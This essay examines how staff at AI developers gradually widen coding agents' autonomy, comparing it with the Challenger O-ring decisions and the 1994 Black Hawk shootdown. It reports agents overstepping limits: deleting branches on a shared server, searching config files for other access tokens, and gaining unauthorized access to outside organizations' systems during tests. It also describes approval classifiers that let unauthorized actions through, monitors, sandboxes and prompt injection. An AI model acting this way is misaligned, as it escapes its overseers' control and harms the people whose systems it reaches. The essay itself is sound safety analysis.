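# Normalization of expanding agent autonomy among AI company staff

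## How staff at AI companies give agents authority

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. Companies that develop the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use agents for much of their own work, from writing software to running experiments on the next model. Their staff have let these agents do more, for longer and with less checking, often after long stretches in which nothing visibly went wrong. This may be a sound response to better models and safeguards, or standards may have loosened without anyone deciding that they should. Researchers who study accidents in large organizations describe two ways this loosening can happen. In normalization of deviance, a group comes to accept as normal what it once considered unsafe. In practical drift, daily practice slowly moves away from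 written procedure.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program called a harness, which runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model responds with the name of a tool and an instruction for it, such as a command to run a program's tests. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and starts the loop again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or when a person or a preset limit stops it. According to OpenAI, the harness's other duties in Codex, its coding agent, include handling failures and requesting human approval when necessary. The harness also affects how well a model performs. OpenAI reported that changing how the harness kept earlier reasoning and compressed long histories raised one model's score on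 the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

At AI developers, much of this work is software engineering. An engineer describes a change, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it is added to the shared code. Tasks can take hours, as when an OpenAI engineer had Codex rewrite an existing tool in another programming language, starting from an empty directory. During the run of about 12 hours, the agent started other agents to help, including a "watchdog" meant to keep the work in line with the requirements.

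### The parts of agent authority

An agent's authority is what it may do without a person's consent. It has several parts that can change independently: the actions the agent may take, the systems and credentials it can access, how long it runs unattended, and the review its work gets before or after it takes effect. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions. They want developers to state which uses they prohibit, whether agents run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

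Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior that show why it helps to distinguish the actions an agent is permitted to take from what it can reach. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server as well. The problem was that a permitted action, deletion, covered more than the user may have meant. In another, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Searching files does little harm in itself. The danger came from what the agent could reach, since a token issued for one job may open systems unrelated to that job.

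The length of an agent's run matters because people approve its actions individually rather than as a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for hours, days or even weeks, and warns that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

A reviewer can refuse an agent's action beforehand but can only repair the result afterwards. Repair works well for code edits, because the repository keeps the earlier version, but not for data that has already left the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, likewise treats after-the-fact monitoring as unsuitable protection against irreversible actions.

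### Prompts, sandboxes and monitors

Staff set these parts of an agent's authority with a few controls. With a permission prompt, the harness shows a person the proposed action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Auto-approve is any setting that lets actions run without a person confirming each one. It may cover a single named command, hand the decision to a second model, or turn the checks off entirely. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent's commands can reach, whatever text the model produces. An automated monitor is a separate program, usually built on a model, that reads the record of an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors can interrupt a session. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has reviewed actions after they happen, though faster checks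 might eventually let it act beforehand.

The number of approval prompts is a poor measure of how much control people have over an agent. OpenAI's security documentation for Codex separates what the agent can technically do (the sandbox) from when it must stop for approval (the approval policy), and an engineer can tighten one while loosening the other. An agent that never asks for approval but runs in a sandbox with no network or credentials may have less authority than one that asks constantly on a laptop logged in to all its owner's accounts. Prompts also help only if people read them. Anthropic's engineers found that users accepted about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up, which they call approval fatigue.

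Both companies have compromised by using a second model to approve actions. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, and a classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible justification cannot affect its decision. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the classifier let 17% through. In most of these cases, it had flagged the action as dangerous but misclassified an earlier remark by the user as consent. Anthropic sensibly concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had disabled all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully read every command. Whether auto mode expands an agent's authority therefore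 depends on how closely the engineer checked its actions before.

### Who grants it

Engineers often give agents authority while they work. According to Anthropic's documentation, one key switches between modes during a Claude Code session, and a prompt to approve a shell command can include an option to approve it and move to auto mode. Engineers also write standing rules that allow certain commands. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had rules allowing every command beginning with the word "python". Because Python is a general programming language, such a rule lets the agent run, outside the sandbox, nearly anything it can write as a program.

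Teams grant agents authority through their working habits. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a group at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. People may review pull requests but don't have to, other agents do almost all of the reviewing, and agents often merge their own changes. Lopopolo reasons that agents produce work far faster than people can read it, so mistakes are easy to fix, while waiting would delay a lot of work. He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible where output is low. Engineers who join the team inherit practices that others have already settled on.

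Company policy limits how much authority staff can give agents. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes settings that users control from requirements that administrators impose and users cannot override. The sample requirements confine Codex to sandboxed modes and block named websites, and OpenAI's network policy requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Within those limits, OpenAI tests different configurations for different teams and environments.

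Product defaults can also give agents authority. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode unless an administrator or the user has set another mode. Anthropic and OpenAI make the tools their own staff use, so changing a product default can also change how much authority their own agents have, without any individual engineer choosing this.

### A hypothetical engineer

Ruth is a hypothetical engineer who maintains the code that prepares training data at a fictional AI developer. She starts using an agent in manual mode, on a copy of the code on her laptop. She reads each command before allowing it, so the work stops when she leaves her desk.

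After two weeks of approving the same test command forty times a day, an employee tells her agent to stop asking about it. A few days later she does the same for every command that starts with "python", because most of her scripts do. This second rule permits more actions than she intended, because she was thinking of her own scripts and it also covers any script the agent writes. It may also extend the agent's reach, since a script can use whatever her account can open.

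Next she turns on automatic review by a second model. She no longer has to check each action herself, so she leaves the agent unattended for the length of a lunch or a meeting instead of a minute or two. The change also makes oversight stricter in one respect, because her tool, like Claude Code, suspends broad rules such as the one for "python" while automatic review is on. The second model now checks commands that used to run unexamined.

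Then a task requires a test on the company's shared computing cluster, and Ruth gives the agent her cluster credential. The agent's permitted actions and reviewer stay the same, but its commands can now affect other people's work. A mistaken command on her laptop could waste an afternoon of her time at worst, while one on the cluster can kill a colleague's week-long job.

The credential stays in place after the test. One evening, with a long job half done, Ruth leaves the agent running overnight. In the morning she reads its summary, checks the changed files and finds them good. The agent has now run unattended for a night instead of an hour, and she has reviewed its work after it took effect instead of before. She does it again the following week. A new colleague asks how she gets so much done and copies her configuration file. He starts with the level of autonomy Ruth reached over time,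 without ever having read commands one by one.

Ruth never broke a rule or asked anyone's permission, and each step was a small change from the one before. The sequence alone doesn't show whether she was right. That depends on what she knew about the agent's errors at each step, how well the classifier handled cluster commands in particular, and whether the morning's reading would have caught a bad change to the training data.

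### Why the developers' own use matters

Ruth's agent could do comparable damage at a bank or a hospital, but at an AI company the agent does different work and may run on a newer model. Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models for its own work, sometimes before public release and sometimes without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how to govern internal deployment, is based on the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. This has already happened with some models. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview among its own staff before giving a small set of customers access. In August 2026, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had an apparently more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. Insiders (the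 staff of companies that develop frontier models) cannot rely on the wider public's experience with a model at that stage, because the public has not used it yet.

Models used inside AI companies do sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by the "privileged tasks" they perform, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. They include models that are also sold to the public, since these can still help train the next model. If such a model had aims its developer did not intend, or if an attacker had compromised it, it could distort safety research, add exploitable flaws to code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. A fault in a training pipeline can spread further than an error at a bank usually does, because every copy of the resulting model can carry it.

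Anthropic reports that staff use Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and product safeguards, often on tasks that last hours or a day, with or without frequent human interaction. The model has no permission to manage access controls, but it still has the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions considered in the company's risk assessment. The assessment therefore cannot rely on limited access alone. It also relies on human review, which covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the deployments themselves.

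Anthropic's staff have described a change much like Ruth's, but across a company. In *How we contain Claude across products*, its engineers write that a year earlier they would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Their reasons are that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, and that restricting agents sacrifices more now that they can do the work of a whole team. They also acknowledge that a single failure could do more damage as access expands. Ruth could have given reasons at every step too, as people whose standards are slipping usually can. When is expanding access drift, and when is it trust that the evidence supports? Are insiders, who work with the models every day and may be committed to their company's mission, more prone to drift than other people who use the same agents?

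## Normalization of deviance and whether it fits agent autonomy

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its solid rocket boosters because the rubber seals in a joint, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returning boosters for more than four years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, introduced the concept of the normalization of deviance to explain why NASA kept flying despite the damage.

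Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, repeatedly went through the same five steps. Engineers found a sign of possible danger. Officials formally acknowledged the risk. Engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched. When the shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for the next one, and people came to accept more damage. In *Theorizing disaster*, an essay on how she did the research, Vaughan (2004) described this as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

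### The O-ring record

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced the damage flight by flight. Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. A primary O-ring sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"), a secondary O-ring served as a backup, and putty shielded both from the burning fuel. The nozzle joint also had a primary and a secondary ring. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach any of these rings, so any erosion meant that a joint was not working as intended.

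Erosion first occurred in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. This remained the deepest erosion of a primary O-ring in any field joint NASA recovered. Officials did not discuss it at the top-level review before the next flight or enter it in the problem-tracking system, so at this point they had skipped the step of acknowledging the risk.

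In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, acknowledged a related problem. Tests had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, so the secondary ring might not seal if the primary one failed. Marshall reclassified the joint as one that had no effective backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, but headquarters waived that requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

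Mission 41-B, in February 1984, began a complete cycle. Inspectors found erosion on primary O-rings in two joints, and Thiokol filed a problem report, which Marshall tracked. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed at high pressure, a margin of about 5%. On 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the shuttle flew a week later.

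A safety test was probably adding to the damage. Before each flight, technicians forced air between the two rings to check the seal, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas reach the primary ring. Only one of the first nine flights had a field-joint problem, but after NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, more than half of flights did. Staff at both organizations knew about the effect but kept the higher pressure because a weaker test could miss a faulty seal.

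In January 1985 NASA launched a shuttle with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in February that cold made such leaks more likely, yet they concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Their 18-page analysis had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

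A flight that April produced worse damage. A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring behind it had lost 0.032 inches. Thiokol's latest model had predicted a maximum loss of 0.070 inches for a primary ring. In July Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal status that required managers to address the problem before every flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived it for six flights in a row. He explained that the old, weaker pressure test had failed to reveal a bad ring and that the stronger test would reveal one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was also suspect.

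In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, though its engineers were still looking for a fix. When asked why, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry of 23 January 1986 marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later said was an error. Challenger launched five days later with its joints at 31°F. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Nobody had made this comparison. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damage and saw no pattern.

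### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan argues that three causes combined to produce this record and that none was sufficient alone. One, which she calls the production of culture, was that the people who worked on the boosters built up, decision by decision, a shared belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. When they first accepted the risk, they set a numerical limit, and later successes reinforced it. Several clean flights after a fix made the problem look solved, and damage came to look routine as it became frequent. Vaughan was surprised to find that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier charts that described the damage as acceptable.

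Their agreement may have been less complete than she suggests. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a joint failure would be a catastrophe. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official NASA category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so colleagues would not have read it as an alarm. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hardly bureaucratic language. His colleague Robert Ebeling told a team working on the seals that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until the problem was fixed. When Vaughan sent her draft to her interviewees, Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He was the only one who objected to her interpretation.

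Vaughan calls the wider pressures on the group the culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and the agency's leaders had sped up the launch schedule to secure further funding. Engineers expect to trade off cost, schedule and safety in any job, so nobody had to order them to take risks. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

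Structural secrecy explains why nobody else intervened. This is Vaughan's term for how division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. NASA's flight reviews began with day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, but by the top level these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors visited rarely and only heard about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. The Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It concluded that they would very probably have waited if they had known.

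### Misconduct, carelessness and learning

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Vaughan recalled that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", and she had expected to find the same. Such managers would knowingly break a rule after weighing the benefits against the risks. But when Vaughan checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures, she found that managers had followed the rules in all three cases. A launch constraint required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. NASA also often delayed launches, including Challenger's last one three times, which suggests that it did not put its schedule before everything.

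According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission took a harsher view and concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made people willing to lower their standards a little. Vaughan replies that managers relied on engineering analysis as well as luck. She is right about 1984, when there was a calculation and a test. Feynman's description fits the second half of 1985 better, since by then a ring had eroded by more than twice the predicted maximum and managers still trusted a similar analysis of the other joints.

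The distinction matters for prevention because penalties may deter someone who knowingly breaks a rule, but they do little about people who believe they are following it. Telling the engineers to be more careful would not have helped much either, because they were already measuring the damage to a thousandth of an inch, modelling it and running tests.

Normalization is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning, since people ought to revise their standards when they get better evidence. Thiokol's laboratory test was evidence about how much damage a ring could survive. A safe landing was much weaker evidence, because the shuttle would also have landed safely if a joint had nearly failed. Engineers who are learning question the standard when they get an unexpected result, whereas in normalization they make the result part of the standard. The Commission found that NASA kept tracking only anomalies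 outside its experience from earlier flights, so damage could drop out of the system because it had happened before.

### The evidence from other industries

Researchers have since applied the concept well beyond NASA. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 papers from four databases, 14 of them on healthcare and most of the rest on oil and gas, chemicals, rail and similar industries. It identifies seven recurring elements, including production pressure, leadership, poorly designed procedures and a lack of bad consequences. It arranges these in a cycle in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, the risk seems smaller, and they take the shortcut again.

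Some of the examples resemble problems with AI agents. Train drivers who constantly saw warning signals came to treat them as routine, much as users of coding agents stop reading approval prompts. According to several papers, a new safety device can also make people feel safe enough to skip older precautions. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly stop reading an agent's changes because a second model now checks its commands.

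This is weaker support than one would expect from 33 papers. Twenty-one relied on secondary data, and seven more were case studies, often of accidents. A single researcher coded the papers, the team did not use a formal tool to assess their quality, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The elements also varied between industries. Reduced sensitivity to risk appeared in eight of nine papers on energy and process industries, but in only three of the 14 on healthcare. Most importantly, Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or close variants, so it is unsurprising that they found the pattern in every industry. We can learn little from that about how common the pattern is or how often it ends in an accident.

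### Three changes in agent authority

Whether Vaughan's concept fits AI agents depends on what standard people have moved away from. At NASA the standard was clear, because the design called for no hot gas to reach the O-rings.

Suppose a developer forbids staff to run agents outside a sandbox, and an engineer uses a bypass to finish a job on time. The standard here is the written policy, and breaking it is the most obvious deviation. But this case may be the least like Challenger, because an engineer who knowingly breaks a rule for convenience is closer to an amoral calculator. It becomes normalization if teammates copy the bypass, their manager sees it, and eventually nobody regards it as a breach. It would then also resemble what Scott Snook, in his study of a military accident, called practical drift, in which daily work moves away from the written rules.

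A company might require a person to approve every command an agent runs, then formally decide after testing to let a classifier do it. Nobody breaks a rule, because the decision changes the rule, so any deviance has to be measured against the company's own earlier requirement. Formal approval doesn't show that the change is safe, since NASA's waivers were also signed and supported by engineering analysis. But dropping the requirement doesn't show that standards have slipped either, because a classifier may well do better than tired people who accept nearly every prompt.

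Normalization would come later, if the classifier did worse than the company had assumed and the company adjusted its assumptions to match. For example, a company might decide in advance that its classifier can miss no more than 5% of unauthorized actions, measure a miss rate like the 17% in Anthropic's test, and then raise the limit to 20% without a new reason. That would closely resemble the O-ring decisions of 1985. If the company had never set a limit, even its own staff would struggle to tell whether they were lowering a standard or setting one for the first time.

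The concept fits least well when a team widens an agent's authority where no rule exists, as with Ruth, the hypothetical engineer who began leaving her agent to run overnight. Nothing in the design of a language model specifies how many hours it can safely run unattended. Her team's earlier habits are a poor standard, because people watch any new tool closely at first, whether or not it is dangerous. Her new colleague, who copied her settings on his first day, has no earlier habits to depart from.

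An earlier judgement about safety would be a better standard, and sometimes one exists. Anthropic's engineers, for example, now routinely give Claude access that they say they would have rejected a year earlier. Whether this is normalization depends on how good their reasons for the change are. But few teams have a record of what they would have refused a year ago. Without one, a critic who calls the change "deviance" assumes what they need to show.

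### Rehberger on trust in model outputs

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses Vaughan's term for a gradual over-reliance on the outputs of language models, especially in agents. His standard, which comes from outside the companies, is that a system's designers should not trust a language model because it is an unreliable component. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes him as saying that a model will not consistently follow instructions or stay aligned, particularly if an attacker is involved. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

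Rehberger's next premise is that companies nevertheless let these outputs trigger actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time the companies become less careful or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

This would make even Ruth's case a deviation, since her agent acts on untrusted output whether or not her employer has a rule about it. The size of the deviation depends on how unreliable the models are, which changes as models and safeguards improve. The argument is stronger for attacks, because attackers look for the inputs on which a system fails, and months of ordinary use reveal little about how it would handle those. Rehberger's "over-reliance" is also broader than Vaughan's concept, because a company can trust a model too much from the first day, without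 any gradual decline in its standards. Willison describes the idea as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but Vaughan found that NASA's staff had followed theirs.

### Barkett and colleagues on AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that organizations building AI are prone to drift toward failure however capable their systems become. They say safety teams, evaluations and written policies protect less than they seem to, because an organization can complete every safety process and still drift.

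They begin with three disasters: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and the wider literature: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The sample includes no organizations that drifted and then corrected themselves.

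They next claim that all four mechanisms already operate at AI developers. The companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. Developers treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety teams work apart from product teams and leadership, and several safety researchers have resigned, complaining publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. Developers also write, run and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work for the US aviation regulator.

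The support for these points is uneven. Anyone can check the point about self-assessment against the companies' published policies. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who argue for caution now bear the burden of proof, as happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this claim were published between 2014 and 2018 and discuss AI races in general, so those three cannot show how a company makes decisions in 2026.

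The last premise is that conditions are worse than in the historical cases. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the AI companies are young, face all four mechanisms at once and build systems that are harder to inspect. Safety standards are still developing, so common industry practice becomes the baseline, which helps explain why it is so hard to say what Ruth has deviated from.

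Barkett and colleagues mostly discuss releases and company policies, but staff often widen an agent's authority during their daily work. Their four mechanisms only partly cover what Vaughan called the production of culture, the shared judgement of people who work on a problem together. That part of her account best matches a team like Ruth's. They also miss a good parallel in their own material, the Boeing 737 MAX. While developing the plane, Boeing expanded the authority of an automated flight-control system in steps, assessing each one as acceptable. The system later pushed the noses of two aircraft down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it.

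Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that normalization is under way at AI developers, only conditions consistent with it. Resignations and revised safety policies could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult circumstances, though the timing of the revisions might help distinguish the two. AI failures are also harder to define and measure than the erosion of a rubber O-ring. And people in AI safety are far more aware of these risks than NASA, the nuclear regulator or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues respond that awareness is not enough while organizational structures stay the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. If awareness, good faith and full compliance are all compatible with drift, it is hard to say what a company that wasn't drifting would look like.

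Their most serious admission is that the full record of normalization exists only after the disaster it is supposed to predict. This seems a little too pessimistic, given the O-ring history. Investigators put the record together after the accident, but NASA and Thiokol already had nearly all the measurements. The Commission found that an August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters, which recommended that flights continue, was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. It also found that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link between cold and damage. AI developers keep records of what their agents do and where they misbehave, so they may already have much of the evidence for or against drift.

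## Practical drift between written rules and daily work

NASA's engineers argued about the O-rings for years and recorded each decision to keep flying, but a group can also depart from a rule without discussing it, while other groups still rely on that rule. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), where he developed the idea to explain how American fighters shot down two American helicopters on a clear day while a radar plane monitored the area.

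### The 1994 shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Over three years, coalition planes made about 27,000 flights in this no-fly zone and coalition helicopters made another 1,400, without interference from Iraqi forces. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, directed the traffic. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another those inside it.

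On 14 April 1994, two Army Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone, picked up passengers at Zakhu, near the border, and flew on towards Irbil, deep inside. About an hour after they had entered, two Air Force F-15s arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. The pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were there yet. Their radar showed something low and slow, but the AWACS controller had nothing on his screen at that spot. The pilots queried the target electronically in two ways. The first query failed because the helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code, and the second got a correct answer for only about a second. The lead pilot flew past at high speed, mistook the Black Hawks for a Russian type that Iraq used, and shot one down eight minutes after first reporting the contact. His wingman shot down the other. All 26 people on the helicopters died.

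*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that officials identified more than 130 mistakes in the accident. Snook concluded, more disturbingly, that everyone had behaved much as one would expect.

### Why the local changes made sense

A standing order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. Because Army helicopters flew to Zakhu so often, the command officially exempted them, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

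The helicopter pilots also stayed on the radio frequency for approaching aircraft instead of switching to the one for the zone. The operation's commander testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. F-15 pilots could turn off the anti-jamming mode to talk to such aircraft, but the list in their orders of aircraft types that required this left out Black Hawks.

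On the AWACS, the first controller normally handed an aircraft over to the second when it entered the zone. Crews let the first controller keep helicopters, which usually stayed near the border and soon left, probably because handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April, the first controller thought the Black Hawks were still close to the border. Their pilots had given him a code name for their destination, but he didn't know which city it meant and didn't look it up.

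One local fix hid the problem from the task force commander. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The head of the F-15 squadron hadn't, because F-15s didn't fly such missions. The commander flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

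These habits did no harm as long as the helicopters made short trips near the border. When the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, the F-15 pilots depended on other people having followed the original procedures. The pilots needed the zone's controller to know about every aircraft in it, but he did not know about all of them.

Drift explains only part of what went wrong. The wrong identification code came from an error in the Army's version of the daily orders, and AWACS crews had watched helicopters use it for almost two years without correcting them. The lead fighter pilot also fired without approval from the AWACS officer responsible for the engagement. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and the command held a safety meeting about close calls a week before the shootdown. The command also put instructors on board with each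 new AWACS crew to explain how local practice differed from training, but on the day of the shootdown one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep.

The missing handover is perhaps the clearest example of drift, but it is also disputed. Snook blames a broken computer terminal that made it harder for the two controllers to communicate. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews didn't hand helicopters over even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, habit explains more of the accident than Snook allowed. But they also found that nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters in the zone, so the crews had adapted the one for planes, which sounds more like filling a gap in the rules than abandoning a rule.

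### The four states

Snook's theory has two dimensions. One is whether written rules or the immediate task guides what people do. The other is coupling, or how much units depend on one another at a given moment. Together they give four states: designed, engineered, applied and failed. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains how an organization passes through them.

In the designed state, planners write rules for units that depend heavily on one another. They plan for the worst case and usually make the rules too strict, because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that a looser rule allowed. This state is stable because strict rules suit the tightly coupled units the planners have in mind.

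The organization then starts working under these rules, which is the engineered state. Emergencies are rare, so the units seldom need one another, and staff learn which steps make no difference on an ordinary day. They still follow rules written for tightly coupled units, although the units are loosely coupled in daily work. This mismatch makes the state unstable, because people have to choose between following the full procedure and getting the job done.

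Most choose the job, and the organization enters the applied state, in which each unit does what its own task requires. This state is also stable and may last for years, because units that hardly depend on one another can each work in their own way, and every day without an accident reinforces the habit.

The failed state begins when an unusual event makes the units depend on one another again while each still follows its own habits. People who have dropped parts of the procedure must still assume that everyone else is following it, because they have no better guide to what the others will do. After the accident, organizations tend to add more rules, which widens the gap between the rules and ordinary work and starts the cycle again.

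Bisbey warns that there was little direct research on practical drift and that what people knew about it came from studying past accidents. So nobody knows how often practical drift leads to an accident, and the same is true of normalization of deviance.

Vaughan explains how a group of people who all knew about a sign of danger came to accept it officially, while Snook explains how separate groups moved away from shared rules without noticing what this meant for the others. As a remedy, NASA needed someone to challenge a shared judgement, whereas in Iraq it might have been enough to tell the F-15 pilots about the exception for helicopters.

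### Rasmussen, Dekker and the problem of hindsight

Snook shows how practice separates from the rules, and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had already offered a reason why it usually drifts towards less caution. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as moving within boundaries. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online introduction to these theories, lists three: an organization fails if it becomes uneconomic, overloads its staff or becomes too dangerous. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third, which is much harder to see.

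The AWACS crew in Iraq was under both kinds of pressure. Defense budgets were shrinking as missions increased, and the crew had only one of the two simulator sessions it was supposed to have before deployment. At an AI developer, reading an agent's commands takes effort and waiting for approval takes time, so both pressures favor less review. The safety boundary can also move, because a given practice may become safer when a model follows instructions more reliably, or more dangerous when a model becomes better at getting into other systems.

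Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, calls the process "drift into failure". Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes his view that it can happen without anyone breaking a rule or feeling unusual pressure. People make small choices that are reasonable given what they can see, and nobody sees how the risks add up.

This makes the idea widely applicable, but also very easy to apply after an accident. Almost any organization has a history of small, reasonable changes, and investigators look for them only after something has gone wrong. Dekker made this point himself in 2004, writing that safe outcomes "may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are". Erik Hollnagel, who also studies safety, argues that such changes are normally a "drift to success", as people learn to handle situations the rules didn't cover. *Rasmussen and practical drift* responds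 that drift also includes changes in how people perceive risk and set priorities. That is true, but those changes are at least as hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known.

The objection is reasonable in the Black Hawk case. An inspector in 1993 could have listed many departures from procedure, most of which never hurt anyone. But the inspector could also have asked whether anyone still relied on the old practice. The F-15 pilots did, and a simple question about who might be in the zone ahead of their sweep would have revealed this before the accident.

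### Anthropic's test environments

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure in which two organizations had relied on the same mistaken belief. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

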